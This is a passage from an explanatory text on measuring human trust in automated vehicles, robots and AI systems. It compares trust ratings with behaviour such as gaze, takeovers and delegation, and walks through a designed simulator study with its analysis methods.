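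If the compatibility principle is right, matching a task's content to the questionnaire should raise the correlation between them. In *Decomposing Self-Control*, researchers designed a task in which people pursued a goal despite aversion, temptation and distraction. Its total score correlated at 0.19 with self-reported self-control, while conventional tasks, including the Stroop task, showed no significant relation. The correlation seemed to come mainly from the temptation part. The result is in the expected direction, but 0.19 is still low, and finding a significant correlation only for the new task does not prove that the correlations differ.

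*Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026), which also found that task scores were largely independent of questionnaires, describes error and differences in content as complementary explanations. They also overlap. If a driver takes over late because a lorry blocked the view, a researcher studying lasting differences between drivers will treat the delay as error, while one studying that emergency will treat the lorry as a cause.

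For self-control, differences in what the measures capture probably matter more than random error. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.80 for questionnaires and 0.45 for tasks raises the average correlation only from 0.10 to about 0.17. For trust, the relative importance of the two is less certain because the reliability of the behavioural measures is often unknown. Random error could well be a major cause of the divergence in studies that stage one emergency per driver. Other influences on behaviour are the more likely explanation when researchers record reliance over many trials.

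Researchers could test this by checking how the correlation changes as they average behaviour over more occasions. Suppose trust really correlates at 0.50 with a driver's general tendency to rely on the car, a single decision has a reliability of 0.20 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90. The observed correlation should be about 0.21 with one decision, 0.34 with the average of four and 0.42 with the average of 16. If the correlation instead stopped rising at 0.25, random error could not be the main reason for the weak relation.

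### Which measures, and compared how?

The claim that trust questionnaires and behavioural measures hardly correlate is too general to be true or false. The correlations in Patton's review varied widely. Some of that variation is chance, but the results for AI health advice show that the choice of measure also matters.

Whether questionnaires and behavioural measures agree can depend on what researchers compare. A correlation across people shows whether those who trust a system more than others also rely on it more. An experiment that compares a good system with a bad one shows whether average trust and average reliance change together, which they can do even if the correlation across people is zero. For example, suppose an upgrade raises every driver's trust rating by 2 points and every driver's use of the automation by 20 percentage points. Both averages rise, but the correlation across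 drivers stays the same because everyone changes by the same amount.

A correlation across people also doesn't show whether the same person relies on a system more when they trust it more. *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations* (2024) found that errors on two attention tasks correlated much more strongly between people than within the same person over time. The within-person correlation can also be the stronger one (see the section on agreement across people, over time and between conditions).

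## Agreement across people, over time and between conditions

Trust ratings and behaviour can agree in three ways: across people, if those who trust a system more behave differently from those who trust it less; over time, if a person's behaviour changes when their trust changes; and between conditions, if ratings and behaviour favour the same design when researchers compare two. The same data can show agreement in one of these ways but not in another.

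Suppose three drivers each take one drive in good weather and another in heavy rain, when the risk is higher.

| Driver | Trust, low risk | Glances at the road per minute, low risk | Trust, high risk | Glances at the road per minute, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| C | 7 | 16 | 6 | 20 |
| Average | 5.3 | 10 | 4.3 | 14 |

Every driver looks at the road four more times a minute when their trust in the car falls by a point. The averages in the bottom row also move in opposite directions, as they should if people check what they distrust. Across drivers, however, the relation is positive. Driver C trusts the car most and also looks at the road most often, and if researchers average each driver's two drives, trust and glances correlate at +0.96.

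These drivers are plausible. C may be a conscientious person who looks up often in any car and came to trust this one by watching it handle traffic. A may distrust the car but find it hard to stop watching the video. An ordinary correlation across all six pairs of scores would be +0.75, but it mixes differences between drivers with changes within them, so it can't be used to answer any of the three questions.

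Two measures can also agree on average without agreeing in any individual. Suppose rain lowers trust by 2 points in half of a group but doesn't change how often they look up, while the other half look up 8 more times a minute but keep the same level of trust. Average trust would fall by 1 point and the average number of looks would rise by 4 a minute, as in the table, although nobody changed on both measures.

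### Repeated-measures correlation

To test whether a person's behaviour changes with their trust, researchers can use repeated-measures correlation, which Bland and Altman introduced in 1995. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) explains the method and provides software for it. The method amounts to subtracting each person's own average from each of their scores, then measuring how closely the remaining deviations follow a single straight line. Driver A's trust averages 2.5, so the trust deviations are +0.5 and −0.5. The glance deviations are −2 and +2. Drivers B and C have the same deviations, so the repeated-measures correlation is −1.

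On a graph, the method gives each person a separate line. The lines may sit at different heights but must all have the same slope. The size of the correlation is

r = √(variation the shared slope explains / (variation it explains + variation it leaves unexplained))

Both quantities are sums of squares that include only variation within people, and r has the same sign as the slope. Bakdash and Marusich give an invented example in which ten people each have five pairs of scores. The repeated-measures correlation is 0.96, while the correlation between the people's averages is 0.13.

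Repeated-measures correlation can also detect weaker relationships. With eight pairs of scores from each of 40 drivers, it has to reach only about 0.12 to be significant, compared with about 0.31 for an ordinary correlation that uses one average per driver. The real advantage is smaller, because ratings a driver gives a minute apart tend to be similar.

A repeated-measures correlation near zero can mean that nobody's behaviour follows their trust, or that some people look more when their trust falls and others look less, so no single slope fits everyone. Plotting each person's scores helps to tell these cases apart. A multilevel model can estimate a separate slope for each person as well as the differences between people, but it needs more data.

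The label a study gives a correlation can be misleading, so it helps to check which method was used. *Physiological Markers of Cybersickness in Virtual Reality* compares heart rate with 11 ratings of sickness per person and reports a repeated-measures correlation of 0.02. The paper calls this an "inter-person correlation", although the method removes the differences between people.

### Trust and the choice to delegate

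In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) used a multilevel model to separate differences between people from changes within them. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science students, each answered questions about seven short videos and then saw an AI system's answers. After each answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate the task fully.

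Trust predicted the form of delegation participants chose, both within and between participants. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). When two participants' average trust differed by one point, the more trusting participant's odds were about 80 times higher (28 to 231). At a trust rating of 2, participants rejected the AI's help in 56 of 122 trials and delegated fully in 2. At a rating of 4, which meant complete trust, they never rejected it. They delegated fully in 27 of 64 trials and still wanted to check the result in the other 37.

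This agreement is strong, but it is between two kinds of self-report. Participants stated an intention moments after rating their trust, and delegating had no consequences for them. At the same level of trust, the odds of choosing stronger delegation rose by about 22% with each further task. Chiatti and colleagues did not design the study to show whether learning, fatigue or growing familiarity caused this rise.

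### Driving at higher risk

Ebinger and colleagues recorded actual behaviour alongside frequent trust ratings. Forty drivers with little or no experience of automated driving each took three motorway drives of about 15 minutes in a simulator with conditional automation. They could watch YouTube videos on a tablet while the car drove. Eight times per drive, a voice over the intercom asked them to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7.

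The weather was sunny on the low-risk drive. On the high-risk drive, heavy rain reduced visibility and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half of their payment depended on how well the drive went, though everyone received the full amount.

| Average | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Times the driver took manual control | 1.3 | 3.3 |
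| Share of time looking at the video instead of the driving task | 42% | 27% |

All three measures changed a lot in the expected direction. The drives always came in the same order, which is normally a serious weakness, but here it probably made the differences smaller because trust and reliance usually grow with use, as Ebinger and colleagues argue.

The experiment shows less about whether lower trust made drivers look up. Rain and swerves give people something to look at, and a swerve is a reason to take the wheel whether or not the driver trusts the system. The researchers also compared averages rather than each driver's changes in trust and gaze, so the results do not show whether the drivers who lost the most trust also looked up the most, as they would if trust guided monitoring.

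### After a failure

On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early in the drive or late. Ebinger and colleagues examined recovery in the 20 drivers who had the early failures. Trust fell after the first failure. It had begun to rise ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it kept rising over the next ratings until it fully recovered. Monitoring rose with the failure and fell just as quickly, with no significant change after that. The two measures therefore agreed in the direction of change, but trust seemed to take longer to recover.

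Ebinger and colleagues leave open whether trust and behaviour really recover at different speeds. They asked about trust 10 and 90 seconds after each event but averaged gaze over whole minutes, so a minute that contained a 20-second swerve also contained 40 seconds of normal driving. Monitoring also continued to drift after its initial fall, and with gaze data from only 19 drivers, the study could easily have missed a slow recovery. If trust does recover more slowly, a questionnaire given a few minutes after a failure could show lingering distrust in drivers who have already gone back to watching their videos.

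The timing of a trust measurement can reverse a result. Earlier studies disagreed on whether early or late failures damage trust more. Suppose a failure always cuts trust from 6 to 3, and trust then recovers by one point per rating.

| | Eight successive ratings | Average | Last rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early failure | 6, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Late failure | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 | 5.6 | 3 |

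Averaging the trust ratings makes an early failure look worse than a late one, because the average includes more of the low ratings given during recovery. A questionnaire at the end makes the late failure look much worse. Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the ratings just before and just after the failure. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, and the difference was not significant.

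### Five drives through a city

Trust can grow over several days while a common measure of monitoring stays the same. Nkusi and colleagues ran two simulator studies of partial automation in which a total of 45 people each drove a 25-minute city route five times, with a day or two between drives. For 22 of them, the car handled everything until the final drive. The other 23 met five system limits on every drive, such as a left turn the car could not make, and the car gave them 4 seconds' notice to take over. Participants rated their trust before and after each drive.

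In both groups, drivers' trust was higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first, but the share of time they spent looking away from the road stayed at about 20%. Someone with only these two results would conclude that monitoring does not depend on trust.

The car's gaze-triggered warnings offer another explanation, because they allowed drivers to look away for only 10 seconds in any 30. Suppose a driver would like to look away for 12 seconds in every 30 on the first drive, and for 20 by the fifth because their trust has grown. The warnings hold the driver to about 10 seconds on both drives, so the recording shows no change. A distrustful driver who looks away for only 6 seconds never hears a warning. On the fifth drive, the two drivers would differ by 14 seconds without warnings, but differ by only 4 with them. The warnings hide changes within a driver and shrink differences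 between drivers.

Nkusi and colleagues think the warnings may have kept the time from changing in this way. That is probably only part of the explanation, because 20% is well below the 33% the warnings allowed. City traffic and a reminder before every drive also gave participants reason to watch the road.

Other gaze scores did change. Among drivers who met no limits, long single glances away from the road became more common up to the fourth drive, though the researchers did not test this trend statistically. The trend reversed on the fifth drive, perhaps because participants expected something to happen on the last day. Drivers in both studies also looked at the instrument display less as they gained experience.

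On the last day, the car failed to react to a construction barrier or to the speed limit sign 50 metres before it, and gave no warning.

| | No system limits | System limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Average trust over the five drives (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Time looking away from the road | About 20% | About 20% |
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
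| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had met limits reacted significantly faster. In a randomly chosen pair with one driver from each group, the driver who had met limits would be faster about 67% of the time. Drivers who had met limits also looked at the instrument display more. So whether ratings and behaviour distinguish the two systems in the same way depends on which behaviour is measured. Reaction times and looks at the display fit the lower trust ratings, but total time looking away does not distinguish the systems.

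Nkusi and colleagues conclude that system limits calibrate trust and improve responses. The evidence on trust is weaker than it seems, because the two groups' trust already differed by about 0.74 standard deviations before the first drive, when nobody had met a limit on the route. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and they ran the studies several months apart. Practice may also partly explain the faster reactions, since these drivers had already received at least 20 requests to take over.

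### When practice changes everything

Two measures can follow nearly identical curves over time without one affecting the other. In *Learning and Development of Mental Models During Interactions with Driving Automation*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues had 52 BMW employees switch repeatedly between manual driving, partial automation and conditional automation. After each of five blocks, participants rated how well they had learned to use the systems. An eye tracker counted how often their gaze moved between areas such as the road and the instrument display during each switch.

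Both measures followed the power law of learning, in which performance changes quickly at first and then levels off:

P = a + b × N^(−c)

Here N is the number of attempts, a is the level at which performance settles, b is the starting distance from that level, and c is the speed of learning. For switching from manual driving to conditional automation, the fitted curve falls from about 43 gaze movements in the first block to 27 in the second and 24 in the fifth.

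The fitted curves for these gaze movements and for one of the learning questions have a correlation of about −0.97 over the five blocks. Practice alone could produce both curves, so the correlation does not establish that gaze reveals how much people feel they have learned, although Forster and colleagues see their results as support for using gaze to measure learning. Participants also completed the switches faster as they gained experience, which left less time for gaze movements, and the gaze counts are not adjusted for this. The close fit is weak evidence too, because the curves have three adjustable parameters and are fitted to averages at only five or six points.

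Repeated-measures correlation also fails to remove trends that people share, although it removes stable differences between them. If trust rises and monitoring falls as drivers get used to a car, the correlation will be negative even if trust has no effect on monitoring. People may still be learning after their gaze pattern stabilises. The number of gaze movements mostly settled within two or three blocks, but participants' understanding of how the two systems differ was still improving in the fifth.

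### A robot that apologises

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) found in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* that average trust was only slightly lower after a robot's second failure than after its first, but willingness to use the robot dropped sharply. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks in one task and counted the bricks left in a store in the other. In each task, the robot succeeded once and showed a happy face, then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust five times in the delivery task, including once before they had used the robot, and four times in the counting task.

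| Average trust (0 to 100) | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the robot | 65.3 | – |
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

The apology seemed to restore 44% of the trust lost in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. But every participant received an apology, so some of this trust might have returned without one.

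After one failure, 90% of participants said they would give the robot another chance with a similar task. After two failures, only 63% did, although average trust was just 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. A fixed level of trust below which people refuse is unlikely to explain this. With such a threshold, a drop from 90% to 63% would require average trust to fall by nearly one standard deviation. The standard deviation of trust between people would then have to be only about 4 or 5 points, which is implausibly small.

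The individual questionnaire items suggest a better explanation. After the apology, participants again rated the robot as friendly and communicative, but their ratings of its competence recovered only partly. The average of all 14 items could therefore have partly recovered because the robot seemed pleasant, while people decided whether to use it again based on whether it worked. Some who refused said that two errors in two simple tasks were too many for construction work. Here too, participants only said whether they would give the robot another chance, so the study does not show how many would have sent it for more bricks.

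### Hands on the wheel

Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, report that two groups of drivers differed in hand position but not in their trust ratings. All 25 drove the same simulated car through eight near-collisions. The researchers told one group to treat the car as partial automation and the other to treat it as conditional automation. Around the time of each collision alert, they scored hand position from 1 (both hands resting off the wheel) to 5 (a hand at the top of the wheel), and took a higher score as a sign of lower trust.

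| Average | Partial automation | Conditional automation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand position (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 2.45 |
| Trust on the Jian scale | 3.56 | 3.70 |
| Trust on a scale by Chancey and colleagues | 6.88 | 8.53 |

Trust is not needed to explain the hand positions, because Petkac and colleagues told only the partial-automation group to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have affected behaviour, but they discuss only the instruction to the other group to be ready to take over.

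The trust ratings and hand positions almost certainly came from the same 25 drivers. These drivers came from an earlier experiment with 48, and the paper credits the ratings to an earlier report. If the ratings came from all 48, the contrast with hand position could partly reflect the different samples. However, the test on the Chancey scale has 23 degrees of freedom, which fits two groups with 25 people in total, whereas 48 people would give 46. The researchers also correlated ratings with hand positions, which requires both from the same people.

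The contrast may be small, however. On both questionnaires, the partial-automation group reported slightly less trust, as hand position would suggest. The difference on the Chancey scale is about half a standard deviation, which is too small to detect reliably with 25 people. The two kinds of measure may well have ranked the conditions in the same order, with only the larger difference reaching significance.

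Across drivers, hand position was mostly unrelated to trust. In the one significant correlation, drivers under conditional automation who reported more distrust kept their hands lower (r = −0.65), the opposite of what was expected. This could easily be chance, because the group had only about a dozen people and several correlations were tested.

In both groups, participants' hands also moved up very slightly as a collision approached. Petkac and colleagues interpret this as a sign of falling trust, but participants could equally have been preparing to steer. They rated their trust only before the first of the eight scenarios and after the last, so the ratings can't show which explanation is right. In the full experiment, described in *Post Take-Over Performance Varies in Drivers of Automated and Connected Vehicle Technology*, trust did not change between the beginning and the end.

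### Where agreement is most likely

The best evidence that ratings and behaviour agree comes from large changes in the system or the situation. In Ebinger's study, drivers' ratings, gaze and use of the automation all changed in response to higher risk, and Patton and Wickens found that trust and reliance both rise with system reliability. It is therefore reasonable to expect ratings and behaviour to agree on which of two very different systems people trust more. The evidence is weaker for smaller differences, such as between displays. In *From Black Box to Transparency*, participants who rated a car's display as more useful intervened less, but these ratings measured usefulness rather than trust, and a simple correlation cannot separate differences between displays from differences between people.

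Agreement also seems more likely when people are free to act on their trust. Ebinger's drivers could watch videos for as long as they liked, while Nkusi's drivers heard a warning if they looked away too long, and half of Petkac's had to hold the wheel. This reasoning is convincing, but the evidence is only moderate because the experiments differ in many other ways.

Trust ratings probably also agree better with behaviour when people give them close to the moment of action. Chiatti's and Ebinger's participants gave ratings within seconds or minutes of the events, and in both studies the ratings changed along with what people did or intended to do. Neither study compared immediate ratings with later ones, so this support is indirect. There is also little evidence that a driver looks up more whenever their own trust falls, since most of the driving studies compare group averages. Ebinger's recordings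 could be used to test this because they contain repeated ratings and continuous gaze data from the same people.

Comparisons between people give the least consistent results. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, drivers with more trust looked at a tablet more often and for longer while the car drove, especially at high levels of trust. However, only about half of the articles in Lee and Gutzwiller's review found that people with more trust monitor less. Ratings and gaze together are therefore more useful for choosing between two cars than for identifying drivers who trust either car too much.

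## Designing and analysing a combined study

Suppose a carmaker has developed an amber dashboard light that comes on when the car has difficulty detecting the lane markings. The company wants to know whether the light changes how much drivers trust the car and how much they watch the road. Researchers recruit 128 people for a 40-minute motorway drive in a simulator with conditional automation. The lane markings are badly worn on eight one-minute stretches of the route. For a randomly chosen half of the drivers, the light comes on at the start of each worn stretch. The other half drive the same route without it. With 64 drivers in each group, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups.

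The carmaker hopes that drivers with the light will trust the car less on the worn stretches and look at the road more, so that they are better prepared for a takeover request.

### Choosing the measures

*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 guide by Kohn and colleagues, covers 30 measures and sorts them by what they capture, such as judgements of whether a machine deserves trust, the attitude of trust and trusting behaviour. Kohn and colleagues recommend deciding which of these to capture before choosing a measure.

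In the invented study, the construct is drivers' trust in the car on the stretch of road just driven. The primary rating is a single item, because drivers have to answer it several times. Kohn and colleagues advise taking such items from an established scale instead of writing new ones, so the researchers use "I can trust the system" from the Jian scale and ask drivers to rate it for the last stretch.

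The primary behavioural measure is the share of the first 20 seconds of each worn stretch that a driver spends looking through the windscreen. Glances at the light don't count, because otherwise the light could raise this share just by being something to look at.

The researchers may record several behaviours. *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (2021), for example, lists four gaze variables and a reaction time alongside a trust rating. The researchers name the primary behaviour in advance because, if a new feature had no effect on any of five unrelated behaviours, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one showed a significant difference.

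Drivers also need something to lose. They can watch a video and earn a small sum for each question about it they later answer correctly, so that looking up can cost them money, and they can lose part of their payment if the car crashes. Kohn and colleagues note that some researchers impose a penalty for checking on the automation, such as a 30-second one.

### When to ask

A questionnaire may cover a 40-minute drive, while a glance can last less than a second. Researchers can ask more often so that each answer covers a shorter period, but each question may change the behaviour they want to record.

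| Method | What it adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after the drive | Covers several aspects of trust without disturbing the drive | Relies on memory and gives one score for 40 minutes |
| Brief ratings during the drive | Show how trust changes from one stretch to the next | Interrupt the drive and draw attention to trust |
| "Up, same or down" reports | Take very little time, so researchers can collect dozens | One missed report makes all later values wrong |
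| Continuous input with a dial or slider | Can show when trust starts to change | Occupies a hand and some attention |
| Interview over a gaze replay | Gives drivers' reasons for particular glances | Drivers may make up plausible reasons |

The "up, same or down" method comes from Desai's work on robots. Participants report only whether their trust has changed since their last report, so researchers must add up the changes. If a driver presses "down" when the car wobbles but forgets to press "up" after regaining trust, the running total stays one step too low for the rest of the drive. A dial has a similar problem, because when it doesn't move, the driver's trust may be steady or the driver may have forgotten to turn it.

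In a replay interview, the driver watches a recording of the drive with a dot showing where they were looking. The interviewer can pause the recording at a particular glance and ask what prompted it. The answer helps to distinguish a worried check from a look at a passing motorbike, which the gaze record cannot do. The interview can't affect the drive because it takes place afterwards, but drivers may not know why they looked up. It is therefore better for finding possible explanations than for counting the glances that came from distrust.

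Brief ratings seem to rank people much as a longer questionnaire does. In *TRUCE-AV*, trust ratings given during the two drives correlated at 0.73 and 0.64 with the trust items of a questionnaire. Both measures are self-reports, so rating habits probably account for some of the agreement. Researchers can also combine brief and longer measures. *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when an in-car assistant should speak, included questions about single events and about longer blocks.

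If researchers ask mostly after something has gone wrong, a simple average of the ratings will understate trust. Suppose a driver gives these ratings around a brief failure:

| Minute | 0 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The average rating is 5.1, although the driver's trust was below 6 for only about four of the 40 minutes. Kohn and colleagues recommend the "area under the trust curve" instead. Researchers join the ratings with straight lines, calculate the area beneath them and divide by the length of the drive to return to the original scale. This gives 5.9, which better describes the drive as a whole. To study the failure, researchers would still use the low ratings.

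### How asking changes behaviour

Answering a question takes effort, and a question about trust may remind drivers that the car could fail. Kohn and colleagues cite a study in which repeatedly answering a six-item workload questionnaire raised people's workload by 18%. A single item measured workload just as well, which supports using one item during the drive.

Whichever measure comes first can influence the other. In the invented study, a recorded voice asks for the trust rating 30 seconds into a worn stretch, after the 20 seconds of gaze recording. The question therefore can't affect the glances it is compared with, though it may affect later ones. But the glances can affect the rating, since a driver who looked up may have seen that the car was handling the road well.

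To estimate the effect of asking, the researchers ask on only four of the eight stretches, chosen at random for each driver, and compare how much drivers look at the road in the following minute. Suppose they find this:

| Time looking at the road | Without the light | With the light | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question in the previous minute | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Question in the previous minute | 38% | 42% | 4 points |

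Here the question makes drivers without the light look up more, and has less effect on drivers who were already looking up, so a study that asked it constantly would underestimate the effect of the light. If the question had added 8 points in both groups, the comparison between them would still be fair, although both groups would be watching the road more than they normally do.

### Matching fast and slow measures

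The simulator, the eye tracker and the device that records ratings may each have their own clock. If the eye tracker's clock loses 50 milliseconds a minute, it will be 2 seconds behind by the end of a 40-minute drive. A driver who looks up one second after the light comes on will then seem to have looked up one second before it. Researchers can prevent this by sending the same signal to every device at the start and end of the drive, then correcting the times in between.

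Researchers have to decide which glances belong with which rating. A rating of the last stretch of a drive should be paired with gaze from that stretch, and a questionnaire about the whole drive with gaze from the whole drive. It makes little sense to treat one questionnaire score as a separate measurement for each of a thousand glances.

*SRL Proxemics* (Zhou, Takashita and colleagues, 2026) deals with the difference in timing by analysing fast and slow measures separately. Eighteen participants each wore a pair of back-mounted robotic arms that a hidden operator controlled. The arms handed them cups and helped them sort packages. In one block the arms followed a fixed script, and in the other they followed rules that the participants had just written, such as pausing before coming close to the face.

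The researchers measured the peak in skin conductance between 1 and 5 seconds after each phase of movement began, relative to the 5 seconds before. Participants filled in questionnaires only after each block.

| Median | Fixed script | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance as the arms approached (standardised) | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.18 | 5.42 |
| Perceived safety (1 to 5) | 3.00 | 3.33 |

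Skin conductance differed significantly only when the arms approached, not when they handed over an object, held something steady or withdrew. An average over the whole block would have diluted this difference. The questionnaires, a slower measure, agree with the skin conductance results.

However, one trust rating per block can't show whether the approaches lowered trust. Participants had also spent part of the session refining their own rules with the operator. They may have trusted the arms more because they had practised with them or liked their own design, and been less startled because they knew what to expect.

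### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Ratings and gaze can correlate for reasons other than trust. A drive that feels demanding may lead the driver to rate the car poorly and keep looking at the road. Researchers can test for this by measuring workload as well.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommended measuring at least two traits with at least two methods each and comparing all the correlations. They described every test as a "trait-method unit" because its score depends on both the trait it is meant to measure and the method used.

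In the invented study, drivers rate their trust and their workload. The eye tracker measures the share of time they look away from the road, a possible sign of trust, and their pupil size, a possible sign of workload because pupils tend to widen with mental effort. The researchers calculate the correlations within each group so that the light can't create them. The numbers in brackets are measurement reliabilities.

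| | Trust rating | Workload rating | Looking away | Pupil size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | (0.90) | | | |
| Workload rating | −0.45 | (0.85) | | |
| Looking away | **0.40** | −0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Pupil size | −0.10 | **0.35** | −0.30 | (0.75) |

The correlations in bold are between two measures of the same trait. They are well above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits are suitably distinct. It requires the bold correlations to be stronger than those between different traits measured by different methods (−0.15 and −0.10), and they are.

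Campbell and Fiske also wanted the bold correlations to be stronger than those between different traits measured by the same method. Here they are stronger than the −0.30 between the two eye measures but weaker than the −0.45 between the two ratings. Shared rating habits may have strengthened the link between the ratings, or trusting drivers may really find the drive easier. Campbell and Fiske thought failing this test was probably typical.

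They found much worse cases in the literature. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected a general impression of each child far more than the child's courtesy.

Comparing the gaze measure with workload can change how researchers interpret it. If looking away had a correlation of 0.40 with trust but −0.50 with rated workload, it would be a better sign of an easy drive than of trust. Researchers who measured only trust could not have discovered this.

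The matrix tests whether gaze is a good measure of trust, not whether monitoring matters. A carmaker that wants drivers to watch the road has reason to measure where they look even if gaze does not correlate with trust.

### Choosing an analysis

The simplest analysis compares the two groups twice, once on average trust and once on average time looking at the road. If the carmaker will call the light a success when either measure changes, testing each at the usual 5% threshold gives almost a 10% chance of a false success, assuming the measures are unrelated. Testing each at 2.5% lowers that chance to about 5%. If both measures must change, the usual threshold is strict enough.

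Separate tests are easy to understand and show whether the light has an effect, but not whether individual drivers look up more when they trust the car less. For that, the researchers can use a multilevel model:

looking = a + b × light + c × (trust on this stretch − driver's average trust) + d × driver's average trust + driver's looking habit + error

The coefficient c describes changes within a driver, like a repeated-measures correlation, and d describes differences between drivers. If c is −6, drivers look at the road 6 percentage points more on stretches where their trust is one point below their own average. The coefficient b is the remaining difference between the groups at the same level of trust. It isn't necessarily the part of the light's effect that doesn't depend on trust, because the researchers assigned only the light at random, not the drivers' trust. Drivers who trust the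 car equally with and without the light may differ in other ways, such as how anxious they are.

Latent-variable models try to separate the trait, the method and random error. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, explain that the version closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea often fails to produce a usable solution, even with simulated data designed to fit it. Their simpler approach estimates the correlations between latent variables, then formally tests Campbell and Fiske's criteria on them. But each latent variable needs several indicators, and their demonstration uses data from 18,047 students. The multilevel model is more realistic for 128 drivers with one trust item and one main gaze score.

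Other models estimate trust moment by moment from behaviour. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or look at the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. The researchers designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75% of the time on average.

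The model is based on the assumption that anyone who chooses the automatic inspection trusts it more than themselves. If they choose it when the drone is less accurate than they are, the choice counts as overtrust. A second such choice within three checkpoints triggered a warning cue. Participants who saw no cues did not change their behaviour when the weather got worse, even though the screen always showed the drone's reliability. Simple cues helped participants to adjust.

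This is a useful way to decide when to warn people, but it can't test whether trust and reliance agree, because the model infers trust from reliance. Someone who used the automatic inspection to save effort would count as trusting it. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) applies modelling over time to automated driving. Researchers need to check any model that estimates trust from behaviour against trust ratings they did not use to build it.

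### The problem with a single index

Researchers may want to combine trust ratings and gaze into one trust score. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point for trust ratings and 20 percentage points for the share of time spent looking at the road, and the score treats looking at the road as a sign of low trust.

| | Without the light | With the light | Contribution to the change in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
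| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.0 | +0.5 |
| Time looking at the road | 30% | 40% | −0.5 |
| Average change | | | 0 |

With the light, drivers trusted the car more and watched the road more, perhaps because they were glad that the car would alert them to problems and responded to its alerts. This could be a good result for the carmaker, but a reader who saw only the index would conclude that the light had no effect.

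Averaging several ratings can cause the same problem. In the robotic-arm study, participants felt safer with their own rules but considered the arms more intelligent when they followed the fixed script. An overall impression score would have combined a gain in one rating with a loss in the other. An index is easier to defend if its parts correlate well and respond to the same changes, but researchers should still report the parts.

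### Deciding in advance how to read the results

The researchers write down what each result would mean before they collect any data, because almost any result can be interpreted favourably afterwards. They could take a rise in trust as evidence that the light reassured drivers, or a fall as evidence that it made them suitably cautious.

They also set the smallest difference that would matter, for example half a point of trust or 10 percentage points of looking. If the 95% confidence interval for the change in looking runs from −6 to +8 points, they can conclude that the light made no meaningful difference. If it runs from −2 to +12, the change is also not statistically significant, but the result is inconclusive because the interval includes changes larger than 10 points.

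| Trust on worn stretches | Looking at the road | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The light has the intended effects |
| Falls | No meaningful change | The light changes what drivers say about the car, but there is no sign that they are better prepared to take over |
| No meaningful change | Rises | The light prompts drivers to look up without changing their trust |
| Rises | Rises | Drivers may feel reassured by the light and respond to it |
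| Falls | Falls | Drivers may be watching the light instead of the road |

Even if both measures change as expected, the light may have caused each change separately. The same problem arises in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, in which Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) gave drivers no information, a status update, or a status update with a suggested action. They report that the results appeared in both self-reported trust and trusting behaviour, but information about the road can raise trust and separately give drivers less reason to look for themselves.

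If only the rating changes, the researchers should check whether drivers guessed the purpose of the study and whether they were free to look up. If only behaviour changes, the carmaker may be satisfied, because a light that makes drivers look up at the right time is useful whatever they think of the car. But the carmaker shouldn't claim that the light calibrates trust.

The last two rows, where the measures suggest opposite changes in trust, need the most care. Replay interviews could show whether drivers who trusted the car more were looking up because of the light. If trust and looking both fall, the researchers should check the glances at the dashboard and treat the light as a possible hazard until they know more.

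### A responsive robot partner

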